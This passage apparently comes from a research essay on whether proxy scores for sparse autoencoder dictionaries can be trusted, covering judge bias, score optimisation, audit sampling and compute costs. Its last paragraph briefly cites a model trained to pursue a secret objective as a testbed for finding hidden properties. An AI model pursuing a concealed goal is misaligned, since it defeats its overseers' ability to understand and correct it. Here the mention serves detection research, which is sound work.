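of the new version's. An improvement of 2 percentage points has become a loss of 0.25. Grading more answers would only make the wrong result more precise.

Steering tests could have this problem if steering with one dictionary makes a model repeat the concept's name, while steering with another makes it bring up the concept more subtly. A judge that misses subtle mentions would favour the first dictionary. People would have to grade some of the answers produced with each dictionary so that the experimenter can estimate the judge's accuracy on both and detect this bias.

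### What happens when designers optimise the score?

Even a properly validated proxy may stop working once designers try to raise their scores on it. The validation covers the ways past changes raised the score, but designers may find new ones. The Matching Pursuit autoencoder, for example, exploits the overlap between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders in general can easily overfit in this way. A validation study that included only ordinary encoders would not have revealed the problem.

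The failure can also be hard to notice. If a company releases every change with a large enough gain in score without testing it, it never measures how those changes affect users. Schultzberg simulated a company whose changes began to exploit the score, so that outcomes got steadily worse as true score gains rose above 2 points. In each period, the company released about 19 of 150 proposed changes without a test, and 31% of those failed to help users. The release rule was supposed to keep that share below 10%. The company still ran A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but the problem showed up in those tests in only 1.7% of simulations.

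The solution is to audit some of the changes that the rule would release untested. When the simulated company ran A/B tests on a random 40% of them, it noticed the problem in 96% of simulations, typically three or four periods after the problem began. For dictionaries, an audit would mean running the steering test on a random sample of designs that had already won on the proxy. The sample has to be random because designers might otherwise choose the dictionaries they expect to do well.

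### Is it easier to measure the task directly?

Most tasks are probably quick enough to measure directly. All eight SAEBench evaluations together take about 110 minutes per dictionary on one consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of one-off setup. Training takes longer, and Chanin needed about 3 hours for each short run and 12 for each long one on a much faster card. The SAEBench probing test also takes less time than the interpretability score, so there is no reason to use that score to predict probing results.

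Steering tests are the main exception, because they take 15 to 23 hours per dictionary. But a validation study would need many of them. Suppose researchers measure steering for 200 matched pairs and find an R² of 0.6, which lets them settle 20% of later comparisons without a steering test, as in the support agent example. They would need $200/0.20 = 1{,}000$ later comparisons to save as much testing as the study used. With an R² of 0.9, they would need about 460, and audits would raise both numbers.

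Few research groups will compare that many dictionaries, although a public study could serve the whole field. Reusing existing dictionaries would reduce the training needed, but someone would still have to run the steering tests. Trying the method on artificial data would be faster, since Chanin trained each dictionary on such data in under half an hour. But the interpretability score can't be tested that way, because artificial activations have no accompanying text to describe.

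A validated proxy would be most valuable for discovery, which has no standard test, but without such a test researchers have no outcome to validate the proxy against. They would first need a set of models with known hidden properties, like the one Anthropic trained to pursue a secret objective, and would then have to count how many of those properties investigators find with each dictionary.
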